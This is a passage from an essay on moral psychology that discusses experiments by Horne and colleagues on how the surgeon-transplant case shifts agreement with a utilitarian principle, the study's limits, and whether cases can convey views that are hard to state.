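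Participants might have remembered their first rating and repeated it, so in a second experiment Horne and colleagues asked some people about the principle only after the delay. In a random pairing of someone who had read about the surgeon with someone who had not, the one who had not would agree more with the principle about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. People seem to have noticed the conflict on their own and adjusted the principle to fit the case.

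The evidence is limited because only about a third of the participants came back for the second session, though their first ratings were similar to those of the people who didn't return. Six hours is also a short time. Some people may not have changed their minds at all. They might have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of murder, then realised from the surgeon case what they had agreed to.

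Even so, the experiments suggest that people can defend a view that is hard to state by describing a case to others. The story of the surgeon takes about as long to tell as the argument for saving the greater number.

Cases can't, however, protect every view that is hard to state. A few sentences about the surgeon are enough because readers already know all they need to judge him. But an account of an old friendship short enough for a stranger to read would leave out most of what makes it right to forgive the friend.
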